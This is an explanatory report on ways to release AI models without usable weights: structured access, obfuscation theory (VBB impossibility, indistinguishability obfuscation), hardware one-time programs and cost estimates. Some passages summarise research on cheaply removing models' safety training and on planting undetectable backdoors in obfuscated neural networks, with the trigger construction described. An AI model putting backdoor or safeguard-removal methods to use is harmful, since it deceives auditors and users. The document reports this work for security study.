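# Distributing capable AI models without releasing usable weights

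## What would it mean to hand over a model without handing over its weights?

A large language model consists of an architecture, which determines the calculations the program performs, and weights, the learned numbers used in those calculations. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Most of the money goes into this step, since architectures are often public and differ little between developers. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a proposal for private use of cloud models, places a provider's "core intellectual property" in the weights and treats the operations around them as largely standard. The weights are stored as files, and a copy works as well as the original, so anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, it put about 2.8 trillion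 weights online, according to CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*.

Most developers distribute a model in one of two ways. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and customers send in text and get text back, usually through an application programming interface (API). The developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model, see who is using it and for what, and charge for each request. The customer needs no special hardware. But the customer has to send their data to the server, and *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) lists further drawbacks: the owner may filter inputs, alter outputs or replace the model without asking, and the customer has no way to check.

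Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. Users gain privacy, because their data can stay on their own machines, and they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. The developer can no longer see how people use the model, charge them for it or take it back. The developer also can't rely on the safeguards, which are the trained refusals and added filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits open-weight models with decentralising power and enabling safety research, but notes that people can modify them arbitrarily, use them without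 oversight and spread them irreversibly.

### Who is caught between the two

Hospitals run into the limits of both cloud services and on-premise models. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* describes a German university hospital that runs its own service. The hospital's staff say that cloud tools that train on users' inputs don't meet the data-security standards required of hospitals, but they concede that no single university hospital can compete with the server infrastructure of a company like OpenAI. In the United States, the health-privacy law HIPAA can raise a similar obstacle to cloud services, and some Japanese hospitals already draft medical documents with models on internal servers, as *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare* reports.

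Local models today are usually open-weight models, and the best of those trail the best closed ones. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* compared models on a narrow hospital task, identifying the findings that a radiology report rules out. The closed GPT-5.3 Chat beat every open-weight model in the test. The gap looks smaller on general benchmarks. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) lists July 2026 index scores of 51 for GLM-5.2, then the top open-weight model, and 56 for the closed Claude Opus 4.8. The Singapore Consensus puts the lag at only several months. Many institutions will reasonably choose the open model and accept the lag. The case for an option between open-weight and closed models depends on institutions for which several months matter, or whose task needs something only a closed model does well.

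Gil Peleg, writing in Agentic AI Foundation's *What agents look like when the data can't leave the building*, notes that the rules on card data and financial privacy that banks follow demand strict security controls and oversight of outside suppliers, but do not generally dictate where data must be kept. A bank that says it cannot send its data out may therefore have decided that supervising an AI vendor costs more than running a model itself. A ministry with classified files has less choice. Demand for on-premises systems is considerable. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that they took 15.9% of world spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025.

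The developers of the strongest models do not release the weights. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* found that Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 were available only through a vendor's cloud, though some vendors now place closed models on customers' premises under special arrangements. A developer who gives a hospital an ordinary copy of the weights has to trust everyone who can log in to the hospital's systems or break into them. Protected deployment would remove the need for that trust. It means running a model on premises or devices the developer does not control, without giving their holder usable weights.

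### Structured access

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford. His *Structured Access* (2022) responded to a debate about "publication norms", in which AI researchers asked which code, models and findings to publish and which to withhold. Shevlane thought the question too narrow, because a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which people can use. Withholding part of the information is a poor way to control the tool. For example, Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the final piece of code that produces text, because the chatbot's outputs were often offensive. Users either could not run it at all or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the complete chatbot.

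Structured access lets people use a model without learning enough to build a modified version of it. Shevlane divides the methods into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Training a model to refuse a request achieves little if the user can train the refusal away. Shevlane compares structured access to DNA synthesis. A laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen the orders, but as others acquire their own printing machines, some biologists want locks built into them.

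For AI, Shevlane preferred keeping the model on the provider's servers to giving users a locked copy. The main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API. This arrangement lets the developer change the rules as it learns, watch for abuse and cut off violators, and the user has no local copy to tamper with. Shevlane also considered ways to protect local copies, including licence keys, obfuscation, and networks built to stop working if anyone adjusts their weights. Shevlane concluded that structured access on the user's own hardware is "an uphill struggle", worth attempting mainly where the cloud is unavailable, as in a self-driving car that loses its connection.

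Critics could object that this concentrates power in the developer's hands. Shevlane replied that open release lets each user do as they like with the technology but gives them no say over what others do with it, and that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access instead of companies. That is a fair answer about who should govern AI, but it doesn't help the hospital, because a well-regulated API still runs on someone else's server.

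Later work has returned to running models locally. Cheng and colleagues, several of them at the Sentient Foundation, want models that anyone can download but that give good answers only when the user has a permission token from the owner for that input. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reports calls among researchers for a "middle path" that keeps the benefits of local execution while protecting the provider's intellectual property. Another proposal is to publish models in obfuscated form. The phrase "middle path" can mislead, since some alternatives to fully open or closed release don't hide any weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for example, also rejects the choice between open and closed but looks to tiered release.

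### Five protections

Someone who asks for a "secure" local model may want any of five things.

| Protection against | Example of what it would stop |
|---|---|
| Recovering the weights | A rival reads the numbers out of the program and builds its own product on them. |
| Running unlicensed copies | An employee takes the program home on a disk and runs it for another firm. |
| Fine-tuning | A customer trains the model on virology papers to add a skill the developer left out. |
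| Removing safeguards | A user strips out the refusals, and the model then writes malware on request. |
| Unmonitored use | A fraud ring runs the unaltered model day and night where nobody outside can see. |

If someone recovers the weights, the other four protections usually fail too, because that person can copy the weights, fine-tune them, strip the refusals and do it all in private. But keeping the weights secret does not guarantee the other four. If a developer sealed a program so well that nobody could learn a single weight from it, a user could still copy the whole file without understanding any of it. The copy would work just as well on a friend's machine, so hiding the weights would not enforce the licence.

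*CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that encrypts the weights, so that someone who steals a copy of the file cannot load it. However, an authorised user's computer decrypts them to run the model. Unless something else protects that computer's memory, a determined licensee could presumably read the weights there, so the developer still has to trust its customers.

Cheng and colleagues make the same separation formally. They ask whether an attacker who holds the whole program can produce a stand-alone model that matches the original on new inputs and, separately, whether the attacker can forge permission for an input the owner never approved. They also show that the obvious design, which wraps the model in a check that refuses to run it without a valid digital signature, does badly. An attacker who can read the program can find the check and delete it, which leaves the original model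 usable without forging a signature.

How much "the weights are safe" promises depends on the definition, and Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, offer three. In their notation the developer trains weights W and applies a transformation, Release, that yields a disguised version W′ for the user to run. The disguise is correct if W′ gives the same outputs as W, up to a small tolerance. The attacker then faces one of these tasks:

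- Weight recovery: given W′, output some W* that lies within the tolerance of W.
- Efficient inference: reproduce the outputs of W′ for less computing than W′ itself needs. This matters for schemes that slow the released model down on purpose, to keep a free version apart from a paid one.
- Indistinguishability: given two candidate sets of weights, W₀ and W₁, work out which of them lies behind W′.

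A scheme passes if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of success, or, for indistinguishability, does noticeably better than a coin flip. An attacker who could efficiently recover W would succeed at all three tasks, so a scheme that withstands either efficient inference or indistinguishability attacks also withstands weight recovery. The converse need not hold, because an attacker might compress W′ into a faster model without finding W. Yang and colleagues therefore consider resistance to weight recovery alone too weak to describe real-world security. None of the three tasks involves refusals or monitoring.

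Refusals can fail even when the weights stay hidden. Some providers will fine-tune a hosted model on examples that customers upload. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training without seeing its weights. The provider could have vetted the examples or closed the service, but nobody can do either once the weights are published. Still, a sealed local model with a fine-tuning feature has the same problem.

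In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and publish every weight. Their Tiered Language Models have abilities that appear only when the user rearranges about 5% of the parameters according to a secret key. In one test, the team taught a 180-million-parameter model 400 invented biographies. It recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Models this size are thousands of times smaller than Kimi K3, the locked material was a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and a customer who leaks the key undoes the lock. Within those limits, a developer can restrict what people do with a model without hiding any of its weights.

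Monitoring is difficult to preserve because the hospital wanted to avoid being watched. CTC at West Point describes private use of an open-weight model stripped of its refusals as having no account, no logging, no content filter and no provider who can withdraw access. A model with perfectly hidden weights on an offline machine would also lack these controls, except that the developer might seal a filter inside. The permission tokens of Cheng and colleagues offer a partial compromise. Instead of the input itself, the user may send the owner a cryptographic commitment, which hides the input's contents. The owner could then count requests and cut off a customer without reading the inputs. That would be enough for billing, but it is hard to see how it would catch the fraud ring, since its commitments would look like everyone else's.

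### Who controls the hardware

How hard these protections are to achieve depends heavily on whose machine the model runs on. If the model is a public download, anyone can run it on their own machine, so the developer does not know who the attackers are, has no contract with them and cannot limit how long they spend. One successful attack is enough, because the attacker can post the result for everybody.

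A contracted partner's data centre is much safer for the weights, because the developer knows the partner, can insist on particular hardware, and can write inspections and penalties into the agreement. Insiders and intruders are still a risk. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes rogue administrators with full privileges who can inspect a machine's memory and extract the weights, and the danger is the same in a rented cloud as in a hospital's own server room.

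A consumer's device falls somewhere in between. The manufacturer chooses the chip, but millions of strangers then keep the device at home for years, and suing them one by one does not deter them. Saini and colleagues, who also count cars and robots among the machines that need a local model, assume the owner is an adversary who controls the operating system, the memory and the graphics processor, and who knows exactly how the protection works.

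Obfuscation, a term that recurs in every attempt to cope with such an owner, means rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can learn its inner workings from its code. Engineers, including Saini and colleagues, also use the word more loosely for scrambling weights so that they are useless without a secret key.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. It encrypts the memory it uses and protects the contents against tampering.

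Attestation is signed evidence from a chip about which hardware and software is running. A developer can demand it before sending the key that decrypts the weights.

A partner can buy processors with a TEE, and a phone maker can build one in. If a public download has to run on any machine, its developer can't assume the machine has a TEE and must rely on obfuscation alone to protect the weights.

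## Can mathematics hide a program from the person who runs it?

An encrypted model file protects the weights only until the customer's computer decrypts them. Obfuscation is harder because the program must stay unreadable even while it runs. Programmers have scrambled code by hand for decades, but without proof of how long it will resist unscrambling. The mathematical theory dates from 2001, when an early version of Barak, Goldreich and colleagues' *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2012) was presented. The paper gave the field its main definitions and proved that the most attractive of them is impossible to meet in general.

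### The virtual black box

Barak and colleagues mostly treat a program as a circuit, a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into output bits. A neural network fits this description once its numbers have a fixed precision and its inputs a maximum length. An obfuscator O takes a circuit C and produces another circuit, O(C). It is a virtual black box (VBB) obfuscator if it meets three conditions:

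- Functionality: O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- Polynomial slowdown: the size of O(C) is at most p(|C|), where |C| is the size of C and p is some fixed polynomial.
- Virtual black box: for every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every circuit C, |Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|).

In the last condition, the attacker A studies the obfuscated code and then answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the first weight is positive. The notation S^C means that the simulator can query C but never sees any code, and the term 1^|C| tells it how large C is. The error ε must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial, so the simulator must answer yes almost exactly as often as the attacker does. If it can, the code helps the attacker no more than API access would. A model obfuscated to this standard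 would keep its weights as secret on a customer's machine as they are on the developer's server.

The definition restricts the attacker to yes-or-no answers because an attacker who could output anything would output O(C), a working copy of the program. No simulator could match that for a function that is hard to learn from queries. Even ideal obfuscation therefore does not stop copying. Barak and colleagues chose the weakest definition they could because proving that it cannot be met also rules out every stronger one.

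### Two programs that nobody can hide

The proof starts with two random secret strings, α and β, each k bits long, and two small programs that contain them.

- C takes a string x. It returns β if x = α, and k zeros otherwise.
- D takes the code of another program P. It runs P on α and returns 1 if the answer is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone with only query access must guess α to get anything but zeros out of C, and with k = 128 there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. To get a 1 out of D, they must submit a program that returns β on input α, which also requires guessing. In practice they see only zeros, so they would have almost no chance of noticing if somebody secretly replaced C with a dummy program Z that always returns zeros.

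Suppose someone else has the obfuscated code of both programs and runs O(D) with O(C) as its input. The obfuscator can change C's code but not what it does, so O(C) still returns β on input α, and O(D) returns 1. If the dummy Z takes the place of C, the result is 1 only if β is all zeros, which has a chance of 1 in 2^k. Someone with the code can therefore tell C from Z almost perfectly, while someone with only query access cannot, which violates the VBB condition.

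The holder of the code could give its text to another program as input without understanding it. Someone with query access has only the program's answers, so they would have to write an equivalent program themselves, for which they would need α and β.

A developer might hope to escape by never releasing two programs together. But it is easy to merge C and D into a single program with one extra input bit that selects which of them runs. The holder sets the bit to 0 to get C and to 1 to get D, and proceeds as before. For circuits there is a snag. A circuit accepts inputs of a fixed length, and the obfuscated program, which contains D, may be too long to feed into D. Barak and colleagues get round this by having D process the other program in pieces. Their modified D does three things:

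1. It hands out the bits of α in encrypted form.
2. Given two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, it returns the encrypted result of applying that gate.
3. Given a string of encrypted bits, it checks whether they decrypt to β, and if so it reveals α.

The holder goes through their copy of C gate by gate, asks D to compute each one on encrypted bits, and submits the result for the final check. Someone with only query access can't do this because they can't see C's gates. This version relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most of cryptography also assumes. The proof doesn't need this assumption to rule out efficient VBB obfuscators, because such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function.

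The result still holds if the obfuscator may take unlimited time, has to hide only a single bit, or may make a mistake on each input with some small probability. In a stronger version of the construction, anyone can recover the complete original source from any program that computes the same function. Barak and colleagues concluded that the VBB approach to general-purpose obfuscation is "inherently flawed".

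### What follows for neural networks

The theorem rules out a method that can hide every program, but it does not show that a particular language model is impossible to hide. The counterexample is, as the paper says, "somewhat contrived", because it contains a component whose only purpose is to expose the rest. There is no obvious reason why training on text would build such a component into a model.

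Cryptographers have also hidden some specific programs. The standard example is a password check, which returns 1 on the correct password p and 0 on everything else. Goldwasser and Rothblum explain in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) that the program can store a scrambled value R(p) instead of p and compare it with R(x) for each attempt x. If R behaves like an ideal random function, the code reveals nothing useful beyond what guessing passwords would reveal. But a language model is much more complicated than a password check, and nobody has a comparable method for hiding one.

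If factoring certain large numbers is hard, the theorem applies even to simple neural networks. Barak and colleagues show that, under this assumption, their counterexample fits into constant-depth threshold circuits. These are simple neural networks in which each gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on, and the number of layers stays fixed as the inputs grow. Some neural networks therefore cannot be hidden by any VBB obfuscator, but it is an open question whether any useful model is among them. A later result by Goldwasser and Kalai, which Goldwasser and Rothblum also describe, gives one reason for pessimism, because it shows that a large class of more natural programs becomes impossible to hide if the attacker may have some related information beforehand.

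Other functions cannot be protected because queries alone reveal them. A linear model, for example, multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds the results to a constant. An input of all zeros returns the constant, and an input with a single 1 and otherwise zeros returns the constant plus one weight. A user can therefore recover the whole model in n + 1 queries. Such a function still passes the VBB test, which only forbids the code from revealing more than queries do, so an obfuscator could print the weights in full and pass. Nobody knows how to extract a whole language model exactly in this way, but VBB does not stop users from approximating one by distillation.

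### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Having shown that the ideal was out of reach, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). It keeps the functionality and slowdown conditions but no longer compares the code with an API. It compares two programs with each other. For any circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output on every input, and for every efficient attacker A, iO requires

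|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where ε is again negligible. In words, someone who receives an obfuscated program cannot tell which of the two equivalent programs it came from.

A two-neuron network is enough to show what this does. It takes a number x and computes f(x) = 2·max(0, x) + 3·max(0, x − 1). A developer could store it in two ways.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
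| Upper neuron | computes max(0, x), output weight 2 | computes max(0, x − 1), output weight 3 |
| Lower neuron | computes max(0, x − 1), output weight 3 | computes max(0, x), output weight 2 |

A and B are different files that compute the same function, because the order of two terms in a sum does not matter. For example, both return 7 when x = 2. If the developer applies iO to one of them, the recipient cannot tell which one it was.

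That is a real secret, but it isn't worth money to any developer. The numbers 2 and 3 are more interesting, but iO does not guarantee that they stay hidden. In this case they can't, because the recipient can run the program and see that f(0) = 0, f(1) = 2 and f(2) = 7. The output rises by 2 over the first step and by 5 over the next, so the output weights are 2 and 5 − 2 = 3.

The requirement that the functions be exactly equal is stricter for neural networks than it looks, because computers round. For example, three neurons might contribute 100, 0.4 and 0.4 to a sum on a machine that keeps three significant digits. If the machine adds them in that order, it rounds back to 100 after each addition. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Reordering the neurons of a large network can therefore change some outputs slightly. The iO definition applies only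 to programs that agree on every input, so it gives no direct guarantee about a model and its compressed version, or about two fine-tuned variants, however similar they seem in use.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) describes how to apply iO to a neural network by converting it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscating the circuit, and converting the result back into a network. The conversions replace continuous numbers with discrete ones, so the final network only approximates the original. The exact guarantee applies to the circuits rather than the networks.

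### How iO can hide something useful

The same work shows that iO can do much more than conceal the order of neurons, although it uses iO for an attack. In its example, a bank buys a loan-approval model from a dishonest consultancy. The consultancy wants a hidden trigger so that a customer who makes tiny changes to an application is always approved. The bank insists on seeing the entire network, and the consultancy hands it over in obfuscated form.

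The trick uses a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. Suppose the consultancy adds a branch that approves the loan if G applied to certain low-order bits of the input equals a stored string r.

1. Let r be truly random. G reaches only a minute fraction of all strings of that length, so almost certainly no input can ever activate the branch. The program computes the same function as the honest model, padded to equal size, and iO makes the two indistinguishable.
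2. Replace r with G(s) for a secret string s. The branch now works for anyone who knows s. But no efficient observer can tell G(s) from a random string, so the bank still notices nothing.

The bank therefore cannot distinguish an honest obfuscated model from one with a working backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues also make the trigger require a digital signature, so someone who sees a few doctored applications cannot produce another.

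Many proofs based on iO proceed in steps, each swapping one program for an equivalent one, or one random-looking string for another, until the secret is no longer visible. Researchers have also derived a form of controlled model release from iO. But such a proof works only if the developer designs the program around the secret, so passing an ordinary trained model through an obfuscator does not provide one. The hospital that wants a sealed model could also face the bank's problem, because weights hidden from a customer are hidden from the customer's auditors too.

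### Best possible, but compared with what?

iO only hides differences between equivalent programs, which leaves open how much it protects an ordinary program. Goldwasser and Rothblum answer this by defining a best-possible obfuscator as one whose output leaks no more than any other program of the same size that computes the same function. Formally, for every efficient learner L there must be an efficient simulator S such that, whenever C₁ and C₂ have the same size and function, no efficient observer can tell L(O(C₁)) from S(C₂). S can therefore extract from the plain code of C₂ whatever L extracts from the obfuscated C₁.

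They then prove that, for efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to iO. The important direction has a short proof. Given C₂, let the simulator obfuscate it and run the learner on the result, so that S(C₂) = L(O(C₂)). By the definition of iO, O(C₂) and O(C₁) are indistinguishable, so the learner's outputs on them must be indistinguishable too.

This guarantee is strong but relative. iO hides the weights if some equivalent program of the right size hides them, but it may reveal them if every such program does. Goldwasser and Rothblum say their definition offers "no absolute guarantee" about what stays hidden. Suppose an obfuscator searches through all circuits of the same size as C, in alphabetical order, and outputs the first one that computes the same function. The search would take far too long to be practical, but the obfuscator satisfies the indistinguishability condition perfectly,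 because it turns all equivalent circuits of equal size into the same circuit. That circuit might be a readable version of the model.

A password check can be written as an ordered decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that reads the input bits in a fixed order. Every such diagram has a unique smallest form that is easy to compute. This form is a best-possible obfuscation among such diagrams, but anyone can read the password from it.

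Obfuscating general circuits gives stronger protection. Suppose a naive program compares x with p directly, and is padded with idle gates until it is as large as a program that compares R(x) with R(p). If R is a one-way function that never maps two inputs to the same value, the two programs compute the same function. An attacker therefore cannot distinguish their obfuscated forms, and recovering p from either would mean reversing R. The naive program is as well protected as the one that uses R, even though its author never used R.

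Barak and colleagues prove a general version of this under the heading of "competitiveness". Roughly, if any obfuscation method can make two programs hard to tell apart, iO can too, provided that the developer first pads the programs to the size that the other method would have produced. This is the best argument for using iO to protect weights. A developer would not have to discover how to hide a language model, as long as some way to do it exists. Whether one exists is unknown, and the developer could not find out by using iO.

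Padding and equivalence limit the hidden marks a vendor can put in each customer's copy to trace leaks. If a mark leaves the program's function exactly unchanged, a customer can run the copy through iO, and the vendor's detector can then no longer distinguish it from an unmarked program. Barak and colleagues use this to prove that efficient iO and even a weak form of such marking cannot both exist. They suggest that marks that change the output on a few secret inputs might survive, and that obfuscation could help conceal the change.

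### From broken candidates to a theorem

For years nobody knew whether efficient iO was possible. Cryptographers published many candidates, but each rested on some new assumption invented for the purpose, and other cryptographers broke several of these. Jain, Lin and Sahai changed this with *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020). They proved that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four mathematical problems are as hard as they appear:

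- Learning with errors (LWE). Someone gives out many linear equations in secret unknowns, working with remainders modulo a large number p, and adds a small random error to each. Without the errors, school algebra would find the unknowns. The assumption is that, with them, the answers look like random numbers.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN), here with numbers modulo a prime p. The equations are similar, but most are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. The solver does not know which.
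- SXDH, an assumption about pairs of algebraic groups linked by a special map. In each group, someone who sees g, g^x and g^y cannot tell g^(xy) from a random element.
- A very simple pseudorandom generator. It stretches n random bits into n^(1+τ) random-looking bits, for some τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

Earlier work had shown that LWE, SXDH and the simple generator would suffice if one also had a generator whose output is a quadratic function of the secret part of its seed. Jain and colleagues built this second generator from LPN. They publish the seed masked by noisy equations, and because the errors are rare, a short list of secret corrections is enough to undo their effect.

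This result persuaded people where earlier ones had not because cryptographers had already studied all four problems for other purposes. Like nearly everything in cryptography, it still depends on unproven assumptions. It requires the problems to be subexponentially hard, meaning that they resist even attackers whose running time grows almost exponentially, not just polynomially. A large quantum computer could also break SXDH by computing the hidden exponents. That matters more for a released model than for a short-lived message, because an attacker can keep the file until such a machine exists.

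*How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to obfuscate programs that accept inputs of any length, unlike circuits, whose input length is fixed. Its guarantee covers only pairs of programs that a certain formal logic can prove equivalent. Earlier constructions required subexponentially hard iO for circuits. This one requires only circuit iO that resists polynomial-time attackers, together with other standard assumptions.

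iO is still not usable. *Obfuscation* (2026), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls the running times of the provably secure schemes "literally galactic".

### Adding a small piece of hardware

Software cannot count how often it has run, because the user can always restore an earlier copy. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked how little hardware would change this. Their answer is a tiny device called a one-time memory, in which the manufacturer stores two keys, k₀ and k₁. The user enters a single bit b, and the device returns the matching key and then stops working permanently, so the other key is lost.

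The developer can turn such devices into a program that runs only once by using Andrew Yao's garbled circuit technique. Every wire in the circuit gets two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The developer encrypts each gate so that someone who holds one key for each incoming wire can unlock exactly one key for the outgoing wire. The user can then work through the whole circuit without learning what the intermediate keys stand for. But a user who held both keys for the input wires could run the circuit on any number of inputs. The one-time memories prevent this by releasing only one key for each input wire. For the input 101, the user takes k₁ from the first device, k₀ from the second and k₁ from the third, and cannot then retrieve the others.

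The user can copy the encrypted software freely, but the copies are useless without fresh keys. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the user learns nothing more than a single query would reveal. The same method gives programs that run at most k times. Limiting the runs gives a stronger guarantee than VBB, which allows unlimited queries. For example, n + 1 queries would completely expose a linear model with n weights, but part of it can stay hidden if the user gets only n runs.

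The 2001 impossibility proof does not apply to the hardware because the user no longer holds the complete program as text. The proof's attack feeds one program's code into another, but here an essential part of the code is inside devices that the user can only query.

Goldwasser and colleagues preferred this design to an older proposal by Goldreich and Ostrovsky, in which a shielded processor decrypts and runs an encrypted program. Such a processor uses its secret key at every step, so a single leak of the key destroys the protection. A one-time memory performs no calculations, and it stays secure even if an attacker sees every cell it reads, as long as the unread cells do not leak and the attacker cannot reset the one bit that records whether the memory has been used.

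Two years later, *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2010) showed that even simpler devices suffice, storing two bits in place of two keys. The resulting one-time programs are secure against attackers with unlimited computing power and don't rely on unproven assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. They can also protect a buyer who knows part of what the program is supposed to do, because the seller cannot secretly violate that part. The paper's example is a poker program whose buyer wants to be sure that it does not rig the cards.

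Goyal and colleagues also studied tokens with no memory of past use. These cannot limit the number of runs, but under standard assumptions they make general VBB obfuscation possible, which software alone cannot achieve. The tokens can be small because their size depends on the desired level of security, not the size of the program. A factory could in theory produce them in bulk before anyone decided which programs they would protect.

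All these proofs assume that the tokens are tamper-proof. As of 2022, nobody was selling the disposable memories that one-time programs need. A blog post also titled *One-Time Programs* (2022), by one of the researchers working on the problem, gives this as the likely reason such programs are not in use. The researchers tried to build them from hardware already in phones and cloud services.

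## What would it cost to obfuscate a language model?

Since nobody sells the hardware tokens that one-time programs need, a developer who wants to publish a sealed model that runs on any machine needs a software-only method. In *Obfuscation*, Buterin counts three families of such methods that are still viable in 2026. The slowest relies on the best-studied mathematics, while the other two rely on newer, less tested ideas.

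| Family | What its security rests on | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative line | Well-studied problems such as LWE and LPN | Above λ¹⁰ |
| Diamond iO | LWE and two newer lattice assumptions | Far lower, but still infeasible |
| Local mixing | Surviving attacks, with no reduction to a standard hard problem | Unsettled, because nobody knows how much mixing is enough |

A scheme with security parameter λ should take an attacker about 2^λ steps to break. Cryptographers usually set λ to 100 or 120.

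### Why the conservative schemes are so slow

Most schemes in the conservative line start from functional encryption, in which an authority issues a key for one function F. Someone who applies that key to an encryption of x learns F(x) and nothing else about x. A developer could encrypt a program together with an input and issue a key that reveals only the program's output on that input. But the user wants to choose the input, and the developer can't encrypt every possible one in advance.

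The standard remedy lets the user build the input one bit at a time:

1. The developer encrypts the program together with an empty input.
2. The user applies a first key. Its function returns two new ciphertexts, one for inputs that begin with 0 and one for inputs that begin with 1.
3. The user keeps the one they want and repeats the step with the next key, until the input is complete.
4. A last key runs the program on the finished input.

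The second step makes obfuscation slow because its function must produce fresh ciphertexts. To do this, the user has to run the whole encryption algorithm inside the decryption algorithm, once for each input bit. Both algorithms are already slow, and the schemes Buterin describes nest further layers of encryption inside them.

File size need not be the main obstacle. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) cites a construction by Bitansky and Vaikuntanathan in which the obfuscated program is about twice the size of the original, plus an amount that depends on the security parameter λ, the circuit's depth and the input length. But the construction requires a sufficiently compact form of functional encryption.

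### One token from an 8-billion-parameter model

Vitalik Buterin puts the running times "somewhere over" λ¹⁰ but doesn't specify whether this applies to a whole program or to each gate. With λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰. If that were the total number of operations, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ simple operations per second would finish in about 28 hours. However, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (Buterin, 2026) puts the running time of the same schemes at more than the lifetime of the universe. The two statements fit together better if λ¹⁰ applies to each gate, and this would also explain why a larger program should take longer. The following estimate adopts this interpretation.

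- To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 8 × 10⁹ of each. This leaves out some smaller costs, such as comparing the token with earlier text.
- The numbers are 8-bit integers, and the sums have 32 bits. A simple multiplier takes about 320 gates and an adder 160, so each parameter needs roughly 500 gates, and the model 4 × 10¹².
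- Every gate costs 10²⁰ operations.
- One chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second without ever waiting for data.

At λ = 100, generating a single token would take a total of 4 × 10³² operations. The chip would need 13 billion years, about the age of the universe, and a million chips sharing the work perfectly would need 13,000 years. At λ = 120, it would take six times as long. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the method would still be useless.

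A developer can avoid obfuscating the whole model, though, by using fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. *MachinaIO*, a project proposal by Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi, describes the method. The user runs the encrypted model under FHE and gets an encrypted answer, along with a SNARK, a short proof that they did the calculation correctly. A small obfuscated program containing the decryption key checks the proof and decrypts the answer only if the proof is valid. Without this check, the user could submit the encrypted weights and have the program decrypt them.

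If the small program had a million gates, which is only a guess, the same multiplier would give 10²⁶ operations. One chip would need about 3,000 years, and a million chips just over a day. The user would also need computing power for the FHE and the proof, but the computation added by obfuscation would no longer grow with the size of the model.

*Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) takes the idea further, proposing a single obfuscated circuit that would serve every application. The proposal is meant for private programs on Ethereum. Several people could create the circuit together, and it would stay secure if at least one of them were honest. The design still lacks some parts, including practical ways to prove FHE calculations and to check those proofs inside the obfuscated circuit.

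### Diamond iO

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, get rid of the repeated encryption. Their obfuscated file contains two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. To enter 101, the user takes a starting vector and multiplies it by the 1-matrix for the first bit, the 0-matrix for the second and the 1-matrix for the third. The result leads to an encoding of the input under a secret that depends on every bit:

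s_x = s · S₁,ₓ₁ · S₂,ₓ₂ ··· S_L,ₓL

Here L is the number of input bits, so 2L matrices are enough for all 2^L inputs. Suegami (2025) explained why simpler designs fail in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop (2025)*. If all inputs shared one secret, a user could subtract one encoding from another, cancel most of the terms and work out the secret. If each input had its own public matrix instead, the file would grow exponentially in L.

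The user then runs the program on the encodings, with the program's hidden parts encrypted under FHE. A final step removes the last mask, but only if the user ran exactly the program the developer specified.

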